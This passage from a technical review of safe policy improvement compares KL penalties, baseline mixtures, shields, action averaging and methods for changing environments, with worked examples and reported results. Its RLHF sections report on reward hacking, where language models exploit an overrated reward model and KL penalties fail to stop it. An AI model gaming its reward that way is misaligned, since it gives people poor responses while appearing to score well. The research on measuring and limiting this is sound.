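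Sarafian and colleagues therefore keep each action's probability between fixed multiples of its baseline probability, such as 0.5 and 1.5. An action with a baseline probability of 1% can then rise to 1.5% at most. They tested this rule on a choice between two options with random rewards. It learned slightly more slowly than its rivals when the better option was less noisy, but it was the most efficient early on in the harder case, where the better option was noisier. A KL penalty came second in that case.

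### Reweighting the baseline

KL penalties are common in fine-tuning language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then raises the language model's score under the reward model. The baseline is the language model before this training. A complete response counts as one action, so for a given prompt the aim is to maximise

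Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_b)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_b(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A large β leaves the baseline almost unchanged, and a small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response that the baseline can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the KL penalty rules out any response to which the baseline gives zero probability.

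With a mixture, the user caps how much probability can move away from the baseline, however large the predicted gain. With a KL penalty, more probability moves when the predicted gain is larger, even if it is larger only because of an overestimate. *GARDO* (2025) shows that if two outputs are equally likely under the baseline, the reward alone determines which becomes more likely, so a reward that ranks them wrongly favours the worse one.

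An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible responses, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The baseline gives the two better ones 49% each and the worst 2%, but the reward model scores the worst one highest. Suppose the scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The effect of β is then as follows:

| β | Probability of the worst response | Average true quality |
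|---|---|---|
| Very large (baseline) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 0.788 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.400 |

Quality rises at first because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, then falls as the overrated response becomes more frequent. A mixture that gives the highest-scoring response with α = 0.1 has an average quality of 0.709. It gains nothing from the correct ranking, but its loss of 0.034 would be the same however much the reward model overrated that response.

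### What happens when the reward model is wrong

Real language models follow the same pattern. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao and others. As the model in that study moved away from its starting point, the score used for training kept rising, while the score from a more accurate reward model rose at first and then fell.

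*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores for bad responses. The researchers trained a language model against a weak automatic judge, with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. A large enough weight would have to stop it, since the model could hardly change. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that staying close to a weak baseline also limits how good the new policy can become.

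A penalty bounds how much the policy changes, "not the direction of the change" (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). The same is true of α in a mixture.

Whether a KL penalty can work also depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Giving a response probability p adds p times its reward to the objective and subtracts a penalty of roughly βp ln(p/π_b). If huge overestimates are exponentially rare, the penalty can offset the reward. If they are more common than that, the errors are "heavy-tailed", and a policy can score arbitrarily high by giving a small probability to hugely overrated responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a policy may be no more useful than the baseline. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not.

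Wang and colleagues tried two versions of robust optimisation on this problem. One maximised the worst-case reward, and the other minimised the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same possible reward. The regret version reached a peak score of 1.43 from the more accurate reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, which are standard algorithms, and only 0.79 for the worst-case reward version. This supports the point of the −9 and 10 example, that policies should be compared in the same possible world. However, regret here is measured against the best policy, so a policy with low regret can still do worse than the baseline. When uncertainty is very large, their method chooses among all responses with equal probability instead of returning to the baseline.

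### Offline learning in 2026

Offline learning uses a fixed log and collects no new data. Many current offline methods build caution into the learning and skip the final comparison with the baseline. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as a design principle. For example, pessimistic value iteration lowers the estimated value of each action by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of that estimate. This resembles the reward adjustment of Chow and colleagues. The resulting policy avoids actions that the log covers poorly, even when they are better.

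Behaviour-regularised methods keep the new policy close to the logged actions instead. TD3+BC trains a network to choose actions with high estimated values and penalises their squared distance from the logged actions. IQL learns its values only from logged actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage, using the same exponential formula as the KL-penalised optimum.

The strength of the penalty strongly affects performance. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied it for TD3+BC on nine simulated locomotion tasks, where an expert scores roughly 100. TD3+BC averaged 66.6 with strong penalties, 41.9 with weaker ones and 19.3 with the weakest. They then split the policy change into four smaller steps and anchored each new policy to the one before, much as conservative policy iteration does. This raised the averages to 69.1, 79.9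 and 41.4 respectively.

The new anchors may not explain the gain. In a control experiment that kept all later policies anchored to the first one, the average score was slightly higher, by 0.73 points. Choosing the right strength from a log alone is also hard, because the researchers saw where performance collapsed only by running the policies. They prove a bound on the possible loss, but it depends on how far off the estimated values are, which the user doesn't know.

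In October 2026, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, proposed shrinking uncertain advantages before reweighting the current policy. They multiply each estimated advantage by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² describes how much true advantages typically vary. With τ = 1, an estimated advantage of 2 becomes 1.6 if σ = 0.5 but only 0.2 if σ = 3. An uncertain action thus has little effect on the policy, whether it looks good or bad, whereas a pessimistic penalty would make it less likely. The method improved average results in board games, simulated robot control and four offline tasks. Its derivation assumes that the errors are unbiased, so it doesn't cover a model that systematically overrates untried actions.

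### Blocking dangerous actions

None of these methods limits danger separately from the expected return. Galesloot and colleagues do so by combining SPIBB with a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky. They build the shield from the log. The user has to mark unsafe and target states and list which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

1. Use the log to calculate an interval for every transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 90%.
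2. For each action, find the worst-case probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. Block the action if the risk of failure reaches a threshold θ, which was 20% in three of the four test problems and 1% in the other.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the remaining ones. Then run SPIBB with this new baseline.

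If every state has at least one action that passes, every allowed action is guaranteed to leave a way to continue with a risk of at most θ. This guarantee doesn't limit the policy's total risk. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of ending in an unsafe state and otherwise changes nothing, while another action leads safely to the target. The risky action passes a 20% threshold every time, but a policy that takes it 20 times in a row reaches the unsafe state with probability 88%. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

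Each method ran 1,000 times on random problems, the boat near a waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. With small logs, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, even the shielded methods' worst runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. With large logs, the two groups did about equally well.

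These results are encouraging, but the comparison favours the shield. Unsafe states carried negative rewards in all four problems, so telling the algorithm which states to avoid also increased its reward. The guarantee is also weak when there is little data. In the random problems, ten observations of an action give a margin of about 0.70 on either side of each estimated probability. Often no action can then pass the test, and the method allows the ones that come closest. The theorem doesn't cover that case, so the evidence that the method works well with small logs is mainly experimental.

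Shielding combines easily with mixing. If the baseline and the candidate both use only allowed actions, so does every per-step or per-episode mixture of them. Without a shield, a mixture can take any dangerous action that either policy would take.

### The methods side by side

Where the table mentions a guarantee, it holds only if the method's assumptions do.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Partial improvement? | Computing cost | Typical failure |
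|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode mixture | Bounds on both returns, a tolerance | Average loss of at most ζ | Yes, in a share of episodes | Very low once the bounds exist | Allows only 0 or 1 if ζ = 0 |
| Per-step mixture | Policy advantage, a limit on advantages | Improvement at small α if the advantage is clearly positive | Yes, with one weight everywhere | Low once the estimates exist | Steps too small to matter |
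| High Confidence Policy Improvement | Logged episodes, the baseline's probabilities | Chance of at most δ of returning a policy below the chosen minimum | Yes, through mixing | Many policy searches | Finds no solution when episodes are long |
| Reward-adjusted model | Model, error bounds, baseline return | No loss | No | One ordinary planning problem | Rejects almost everything |
| Robust model | Model, error bounds, baseline return | No loss | No | Planning with a worst case for each action | Rejects policies over risks they share with the baseline |
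| Robust baseline regret | Model, error bounds, baseline policy | No loss | Yes, by state | NP-hard, though an approximation is fast | The approximation ignores errors in baseline actions |
| SPIBB | Log, baseline policy, count threshold | Limited loss, but only with huge logs | Yes, by state and action | One restricted planning problem | Changes little where data are scarce |
| Trust region | Advantages under the current policy | Improvement in theory, little in practice | Yes | Repeated network training | Follows wrong advantage estimates |
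| KL penalty | Rewards or values, baseline probabilities | A policy near the baseline, with no promise about true return | Yes, among actions the baseline takes | Network training | Exploits overestimated rewards |
| Pessimistic offline learning | Log, a measure of uncertainty | Bounds in simple models, rarely with neural networks | Yes | Planning or network training | Avoids good actions with little data |
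| Shield with SPIBB | Log, unsafe and target states, possible transitions | Every allowed action leaves a fairly safe way to continue | Yes, among allowed actions | Worst-case planning, then SPIBB | Small risks add up over many steps |

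## Is it safe to average the actions themselves?

When actions are numbers, such as speeds, steering angles or charging rates, an engineer can average the two policies' commands instead of drawing one at random:

u = (1 − α) u_b + α u_c

Suppose the baseline's command u_b is 1 metre per second, the candidate's command u_c is 2, and the candidate's weight α is 0.25. A robot that averages the actions moves steadily at 1.25 metres per second. A per-step mixture has the same average speed but repeatedly switches between 1 and 2. Whatever the right speed is, this switching adds α(1 − α)(u_c − u_b)², about 0.19 here, to the average squared error.

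Averaging is common in shared control, where a person and a program steer a machine together. The mobile robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives equal weight to the operator's joypad and an obstacle-avoidance program. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, still list such blending among the most widely used methods. Averaging doesn't work for every kind of action, though. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of "up" and "right", which don't combine into a single command.

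### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose an obstacle straight ahead blocks every heading within 10 degrees of the centre. The baseline steers 20 degrees left and the candidate 20 degrees right. Both headings are safe, but the averaged heading is 40α − 20 degrees, so the robot hits the obstacle for any α between 0.25 and 0.75. A per-episode mixture always avoids the obstacle, but a per-step mixture with many short steps zigzags roughly along the averaged heading and can also crash.

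Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes this failure and adds that it can be very hard to predict when it will occur. He illustrates this only with drawings and thought experiments, but one counterexample is enough to show that averaging isn't safe in general. Averaging is guaranteed to preserve safety only if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that every action on the straight line between two safe actions is also safe.

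Trautman's remedy is to consider several possible routes for both the operator and the program, then pick the most probable combination. If the operator wants to go left and the program's second-best route is also on the left, the method can choose that route. This requires good probability models of both the operator and the program.

Guler and colleagues keep the average and put a safety filter after it. The filter looks for joint movements that make a robot arm follow the averaged command as closely as possible while limiting how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. The limit tightens as the arm gets closer. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, the filter reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without hurting task performance. Violations were still possible because the solver meets its constraints only approximately.

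### Averaging with an unreliable forecast

Averaging is much easier to analyse when the two commands differ only in how they use a forecast. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study this case. (This is a different Li from the one behind StepMix.) Their system is linear:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

Here x is the distance from a target, u is the command and w is a disturbance, such as the next turn in a path that a robot has to follow. The cost grows with the squares of x and u. A machine-learning system forecasts all the disturbances, but its forecasts ŵ are not guaranteed to be accurate.

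The baseline ignores the forecasts and uses the standard feedback rule u = −Kx. The candidate adds a correction that would be optimal if the forecasts were right. The average of the two is

u_t = −K x_t − α G v_t(ŵ)

where v_t(ŵ) is a weighted sum of the present and future forecasts and G is a fixed matrix. The authors write λ for α and call this λ-confident control. Both commands contain the same feedback term, so α only scales the correction and can't destabilise the system.

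The extra cost compared with perfect foresight depends on v_t(w − αŵ), squared and added up over time. If every forecast is c times the true disturbance, the extra cost is exactly (1 − αc)² times the baseline's:

| Forecast | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Twice too large | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Right size, wrong sign | 1.21 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Ten times too large, wrong sign | 4 | 36 | 121 |

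Consistency and robustness describe this trade-off. Both are based on the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of a controller's cost to the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight. Consistency is this ratio when the forecasts are perfect, and robustness is the ratio when they may be arbitrarily wrong. Lower is better for both. Neither compares the controller with the baseline directly, so a controller with good robustness can still do worse than the baseline on a particular run.

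To get a bound for any forecast, write w − αŵ as (1 − α)w − α(ŵ − w). The first part is the cost of using too little of the forecast, and the second is the cost of its errors. Bounding the two parts separately gives the first expression in the braces below, and bounding w and αŵ separately gives the second:

ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ α²ε/OPT + (1 − α)²/C, 1/C + α²W/OPT }

OPT is the cost with perfect foresight, ε measures the forecast errors, and W measures the size of the forecasts. C and ‖H‖ depend only on the system.

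At α = 1, perfect forecasts give a ratio of 1, the best possible, but the bound grows without limit as the forecasts become more extreme. At α = 0, the bound is 1 + 2‖H‖/C however bad the forecasts are. For any fixed α above zero, the worst-case bound still depends on W, so robustness requires a limit on the size of the forecasts.

The first expression is smallest when α = OPT/(OPT + Cε), and the bound is then never worse than the baseline's. Because ε isn't known in advance, the researchers add a self-tuning version that at each step uses the α that would have worked best on the disturbances seen so far. If every forecast has been twice the actual disturbance, it picks α = 0.5. Its guarantee contains an extra term that grows when the disturbances or forecasts vary a lot over time. In simulations of robot tracking and electric-car charging, it did almost as well as the best fixed α for each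 level of error.

The paper also shows why consistency and robustness aren't enough. A controller can do about as well as possible on both by following the forecasts until the first noticeable error and ignoring them from then on. But real forecasts always contain some error, so this controller would hardly ever use them. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) therefore lists a third requirement, smoothness, meaning that performance should worsen only gradually as the errors grow.

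### When the average is unstable

A learned policy that replaces the whole feedback rule is more dangerous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that averaging two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller alone brings the system to its target.

Here is a small example. A machine has two errors, x and y, which should both go to zero. At each step they change as follows:

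| Controller | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5x + 4y | 0.5y |
| Candidate | 0.5x | 4x + 0.5y |
| Average at α = 0.5 | 0.5x + 2y | 2x + 0.5y |

Under the baseline, y halves at every step, and once y is small, x shrinks toward zero too. The candidate does the same with x and y swapped. But under the average, each error makes the other grow. If both start at 1, they are 2.5 after one step and 6.25 after two. The machine is unstable at every α between about 0.016 and 0.984, which includes a mix with only 2% of the candidate.

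A smaller α doesn't solve the problem in general. For practically any linear baseline and any α strictly between 0 and 1, some candidate stabilises the system on its own but makes the average unstable. The theorem applies to systems with at least two dimensions in which the commands can move the state in every direction. In the example, raising the candidate's 4 to 400 lowers the limit on α from 0.016 to about 0.00016.

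Picking a controller at random on every step wouldn't help either, because the expected errors would follow the same equations as under averaging. A per-episode mixture would be stable, since it runs one controller throughout each episode.

### Lowering the weight during a run

The same 2022 paper proposes a rule that restores stability. The system now has a known linear part and an unknown nonlinear part. The baseline is a feedback rule designed for the linear part, and the candidate is a neural network that the user can't change. The rule works as follows:

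1. Start with α = 1.
2. At each step, estimate from the states and commands so far which α would have worked best.
3. Use that estimate or the previous α minus a fixed amount d, whichever is lower. If the estimate isn't positive, or the previous α was no more than d, set α to 0.

The learned policy's weight never rises, unlike in Ni and Kamgarpour's method. With d = 0.05, it reaches zero within 20 steps unless the system hits its target exactly before then. The version with the stability proof therefore mostly hands control gradually to the baseline, whose behaviour then keeps the system stable.

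Stability also requires that, when the state and command change, the unknown part changes by at most (1 − ρ)/(C_F(1 + ‖K‖)) times as much, where errors under the baseline shrink like C_F ρᵗ in the linear model. With ρ = 0.9 and C_F = ‖K‖ = 1, the limit is 5%. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that errors shrink eventually. With a bad candidate, the bound can double at every step before the handover, growing by a factor of about a million over 20 steps. A limit on total cost also requires a candidate whose commands are already close to optimal.

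The researchers tested the rule on two problems. When balancing a pole on a cart, it kept the pole stable from starting angles at which two of the four learned policies failed. In the other test, they trained a policy to charge electric cars on data from summer 2019 and ran it on later periods:

| Period | Learned policy | Adaptive average |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
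| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The adaptive average earned 7% less while drivers behaved as in the training data and 27% more after the pandemic had changed their habits. The comparison doesn't include the baseline alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining the policies. The researchers acknowledge that the charging problem violates some of the theorem's assumptions. The experiments also capped the learned weight at 0.2 instead of using a fixed d.

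### Staying within a distance of the baseline

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) keeps the executed action within a radius R_t of the baseline's action at each step. Within that radius, the method chooses the action closest to the candidate's. If the baseline's action is 4, the candidate's is 10 and the radius is 5, the system executes 9.

If only the two actions are known, the method sets the radius to α times the distance between them, which is the same as averaging them. Consistency then falls short of the ideal by an amount proportional to 1 − α, and robustness falls short of the baseline's by an amount proportional to α. The paper proves that this version can't do substantially better on both at once. The proof covers only this way of setting the radius, so it doesn't rule out a better method that also uses only the actions.

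The method can do better if the candidate also supplies Q-values, its predictions of the total future cost after each action. Events can contradict these predictions. Suppose the predicted future cost was 10. The next step costs 3, and the prediction for the remaining steps is now 9. The total has risen to 12, so the error is 2. The radius shrinks as such errors add up:

R_t = max{ 0, |u_c − u_b| − k × (sum of errors so far) }

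The constant k combines a setting the user chooses with a limit on how steeply the Q-values change. With k = 0.5, an error of 2 reduces the radius in the example from 6 to 5, and a total error of 12 reduces it to zero, which leaves only the baseline. As long as the predictions are accurate, the system follows the candidate completely.

With a suitable setting, this version achieves perfect consistency, and its robustness approaches the baseline's as the run gets longer. A method that uses only the actions can't achieve this, because an unusual action doesn't show whether it is very good or wrong.

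The guarantee requires that the effects of earlier actions fade under the baseline, so that following a bad candidate for a while does limited lasting damage. It also assumes that a small change in an action changes the cost only slightly. The obstacle example violates this second assumption, because a slightly different heading can cause a crash.

### Where the trade-off stands

The most complete recent result is for averaging forecasts rather than actions. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) averages a learned forecast with a default one, plans several steps ahead using the averaged forecast, carries out the first action and then plans again. This is the same as averaging actions when the problem is linear and has no constraints. In a nonlinear problem, the planner instead chooses a complete action for the averaged forecast and checks it against the constraints. The guarantee that the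 real system also meets the constraints relies on the strong assumption that an action allowed under one possible forecast is allowed under all of them.

The weight adapts as the true values become known, and unlike in the 2022 rule, it can rise again. Let E_c and E_b be the total squared errors of the learned and default forecasts. Apart from the costs of learning and of planning only a few steps ahead, the bound depends on

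E_c E_b / (E_c + E_b)

which is always below the smaller of the two. If E_b is 1, this is 0.09 for a good forecast with E_c = 0.1 and 0.99 for a terrible one with E_c = 100. In a simulated tracking task, Li corrupted the forecasts during the middle third of the run. A controller that relied on them completely became unstable, while the adaptive weight dropped almost to zero and the method had the lowest total cost.

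For the linear problem, Li also gives a lower bound that matches this result up to constant factors. The theorem is stated for any policy, but its proof covers only controllers that multiply the forecasts by a fixed weight. In their September 2026 survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues call a trade-off tight only if a lower bound rules out every better pair of consistency and robustness in the same model. By that standard, Li's proof shows that the trade-off is tight for fixed-weight controllers, but not for all controllers.

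*React to Surprises* (2025) avoids the need for a mixing weight by building learned controllers whose structure guarantees stability, whatever happens in training. In its experiments, ordinary neural-network policies didn't reliably learn to stabilise the system, and some became unstable when they ran for longer than in training. According to the paper, more training and tuning might have fixed this.

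Li leaves open how tight the bound is for nonlinear systems and how to extend the method to a learned policy that outputs actions instead of forecasts. Such a policy gives the controller no prediction to compare with what happens, unless it also outputs Q-values.

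## Which assumptions fail in practice?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a known, trusted baseline, an unchanging environment and a reward that measures the right thing. Many also assume accurate value estimates. Any of these assumptions may fail in a shop, in a hospital or on a robot.

### The baseline may exist only in the log

SPIBB and High Confidence Policy Improvement both require the probability that the baseline takes each action in a given state. When people made the decisions, the log records their actions but not these probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from how often each action was taken in each state. If doctors chose a drug 30 of the 100 times a state appears in the log, the estimated baseline chooses it with probability 0.3 in that state.

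Suppose a method guarantees a loss of at most ζ when the baseline is known. With the estimated baseline, the possible loss relative to the real one grows to

ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N))

where N is the number of recorded episodes, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra term is 15.9 after 1,000 episodes, although returns there lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 25 million episodes. Changing the method's settings doesn't help. If it did, as Simão and colleagues point out, one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

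Results in the experiments were much better than the bound guarantees. On random problems with 50 states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, although its worst results were poorer when logs were small. The simulated helicopter problem was harder. The next table shows average returns from 1,000 logs of 3,000 steps each, with the share of learned policies that beat the true baseline in brackets.

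| Baseline given to the method | Its own return | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.85 (93%) | 2.99 (99%) |
| Neural network trained to copy it | 1.47 | 2.29 (58%) | 2.48 (76%) |
| Estimate from counts of similar states | 1.22 | 2.23 (51%) | 2.66 (79%) |

With a log of 10,000 steps, at least 93% of the policies beat the true baseline, whichever estimate the method used. Estimating the baseline can therefore work, but with the smaller log only about half of SPIBB's policies beat the true baseline.

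Mixing with a poor copy is also risky. At α = 0, the neural copy earns 0.80 less than the real baseline. A per-episode mixture of this copy and a candidate worth 2.85 needs α of at least 0.58 to match the real baseline's 2.27, so a small α is no longer the cautious choice. A hospital whose doctors are still at work can avoid needing a copy by giving a share α of patients to the new policy and leaving the rest to the doctors.

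### The baseline may be unsafe

Suppose a safety rule allows an average of five harmful events per episode, and the baseline causes ten. If the candidate causes two, a per-episode mixture meets the rule only if

10(1 − α) + 2α ≤ 5

which means that α must be at least 0.625. Here safety sets a minimum for α, and returning to the baseline when in doubt breaks the rule. If the candidate causes six events, no mixture of the two is acceptable.

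Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, use such a baseline as a guide that the learner may leave behind. Each update of their algorithm, SPACE, has three steps:

1. Change the policy to raise the expected reward, within a trust region.
2. Move the result back to within a chosen distance of the baseline.
3. Move it to the nearest policy that appears to meet the safety limit.

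The permitted distance between the learned policy and the baseline starts small. If the last update raised the safety cost or lowered the reward, the algorithm increases this distance by an amount proportional to the squared gap between the cost and its limit. This prevents a bad baseline from keeping the policy in an unsafe region.

SPACE was tested on two simulated robots, two traffic problems and a racing game in which the driver could brake at most five times. It was the only method that ended up within the limits on every task. On average it earned 40% more reward than the other methods, with a tenth of the violations. In the racing game, it learned from a human player who scored very poorly. On one robot task, the flexible distance led to 2.3 times the reward of a fixed distance.

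However, SPACE doesn't keep every policy safe during learning. Its third step relies on an approximation of the cost, and in the experiments the policies met the limits only after some training. Each result comes from only five runs. Yang and colleagues add that the permitted distance from the baseline may never grow enough to allow the best policy.

Galesloot and colleagues use a shield to remove dangerous actions from the baseline before running SPIBB. The improvement guarantee is then relative to the shielded baseline rather than the original. If the shield removed high-return actions, the new policy may have a lower return than the original baseline.

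### The world may change

Suppose that last year two in three visitors really did come back after seeing a pop-up. The pop-up was then worth $15 per visitor, and a large log would have justified showing it to everybody. If visitors have since grown tired of it and only one in three comes back, it is now worth $8.57 per visitor, and the old guarantee, though correct for last year's visitors, no longer applies.

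Small changes can matter a lot over a long horizon. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that if the next-state probabilities move by at most ε_P in L1 distance between episodes, and expected rewards by at most ε_R, a policy's return can change per episode by up to

γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, fixed rewards and transition probabilities that change by at most ε_P = 0.01 per episode, a policy's expected return can change by up to 0.9 per episode. There is an example that attains this limit. Returns range from −10 to 10, so after 23 episodes an old estimate may be worthless.

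The SPIN method instead assumes that each policy's return follows a smooth trend over time. It uses importance sampling to estimate what a policy would have earned in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. To find the margin of error, it repeatedly flips the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve at random and refits the curve. SPIN adopts a candidate policy only if the lower bound on its future return exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's, with both bounds computed on data not used to find the candidate.

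Chandak and colleagues compared a method that allows for change with a similar one that assumes no change, using a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. Both methods aimed to keep the share of updates worse than the baseline below 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN: gain | SPIN: failures | No-change method: gain | No-change method: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
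| 0 | 0.62 | 0% | 0.85 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 0.07 | 11.9% |

The method that ignored change was least safe when change was slow. When change was fast, returns varied so much that this method often couldn't confirm an improvement, so it kept the baseline. In a simulation of insulin treatment, both methods gained about the same, but only SPIN stayed near the 5% target, which it slightly exceeded in the table. SPIN's guarantee holds exactly only as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

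SPIN also can't handle sudden jumps, or changes that the policy itself causes. The shop therefore couldn't use it if showing pop-ups made visitors tired of them.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, detect them by checking how likely recent transitions were under a learned model. Their guarantee limits regret but doesn't ensure that performance stays above a baseline. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, restrict updates to a region of policies certified as safe on an earlier task. This preserves safety on that task but doesn't guarantee it on the new one. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy can become unsafe right after a change, before its long-run performance visibly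 drops, so someone who monitors only the average return may react too late.

A small α gives some protection without any forecast. The shop's limit of 12.5% already allows for nobody coming back after a pop-up, so it still holds if visitors grow tired of pop-ups. But if the banner's value rose from $10 to $20, the same α could cost $1.75 per visitor instead of 50 cents.

### Neural networks give unreliable values

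The Kakade–Langford bound requires the policy advantage and a limit on the size of the candidate's advantage, positive or negative, in every state. A neural network learns its value estimates from the states in its training data, and its error in other states is unknown. Conservative policy iteration would also have to store a separate network for every candidate so far.

*Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) solved the storage problem by training one policy network to imitate the mixture. Suppose the network gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, the value estimates favour the first, and α is 0.1. The training targets are then 0.55 and 0.45. Once the network has learned such targets across many states, a copy of it serves as the old policy in the next round. The system needs to store only the current policy and value networks and a recent copy of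 each.

They also let α vary during training. One of their rules sets it to

α = α₀ × (average estimated advantage)/(largest estimated advantage)

with moving estimates of both quantities and a constant α₀ that the user chooses. Another rule divides by the largest estimated value instead. With that second rule and α₀ = 0.1, the method averaged about 480 out of 500 points on Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, with a standard deviation of about 20 between runs. An ordinary deep Q-network averaged 300, with a standard deviation of about 200. The researchers had deliberately left the ordinary network's poor settings unchanged, so the comparison shows that mixing can stabilise a badly tuned learner. A constant α of 0.001 was also stable but slow.

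On Atari, the method beat the deep Q-network in 15 of 20 games and more than doubled its score in some, but learning was not clearly more stable. Scores were also higher when the system mostly chose the action with the highest estimated value instead of following the mixed policy. The reported results use that setup, so the mixture influenced how the values were learned but didn't choose the actions. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations lose the original guarantee, so the results support mixing as a training technique but not as a safety measure.

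Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable Critics* that cautious policy updates address the wrong problem, because their guarantees assume accurate values for every state and action, which is unrealistic when those values are approximated. Their alternative, Reliable Policy Iteration, makes the value estimates cautious and then replaces the policy outright.

Let f be the estimated value of each action in each state. When they set a mixing weight, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues require f to be at most the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of f at the next step, for every state and action. In the shop, an estimate of $8 for always showing the banner passes because it is below $4 + 0.6 × $8 = $8.80. An estimate of $12 fails because it is above $4 + 0.6 × $12 = $11.20. Only estimates up to the true value of $10 pass. The method picks the function farthest from the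 previous estimate among those that pass and are nowhere lower than that estimate.

If f satisfies this condition, it can't exceed the policy's true value, because repeatedly replacing f with the right-hand side gives numbers that never decrease and that approach the true value. The next policy takes the action with the highest f in every state, which can't lower the right-hand side. So f also satisfies the condition for the new policy and is a lower bound on its value.

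The estimates therefore never fall, even if a policy's true return does. The new policy may still be worse than the old one, because f may be far below what the old policy earned. With the shop's faulty model, the pop-up's estimate of $14 passes, although the pop-up is worth only $8.57.

The practical version learns from samples and turns the conditions into penalties, so the proof no longer covers it. It still did well over 25 training runs on Cartpole:

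| Method | Steps until it first solved the task | Share of training in which the estimate was a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 30,140 | 23% |
| PPO | 14,820 | 47% |
| Reliable Policy Iteration | 14,810 | 99% |

The result shows that Reliable Policy Iteration's estimates were far safer to rely on. It doesn't show that caution about the policy is a mistake, because PPO, which uses cautious updates, learned just as fast. On a second balancing task, with continuous actions, Reliable Policy Iteration learned faster than PPO and two other methods.

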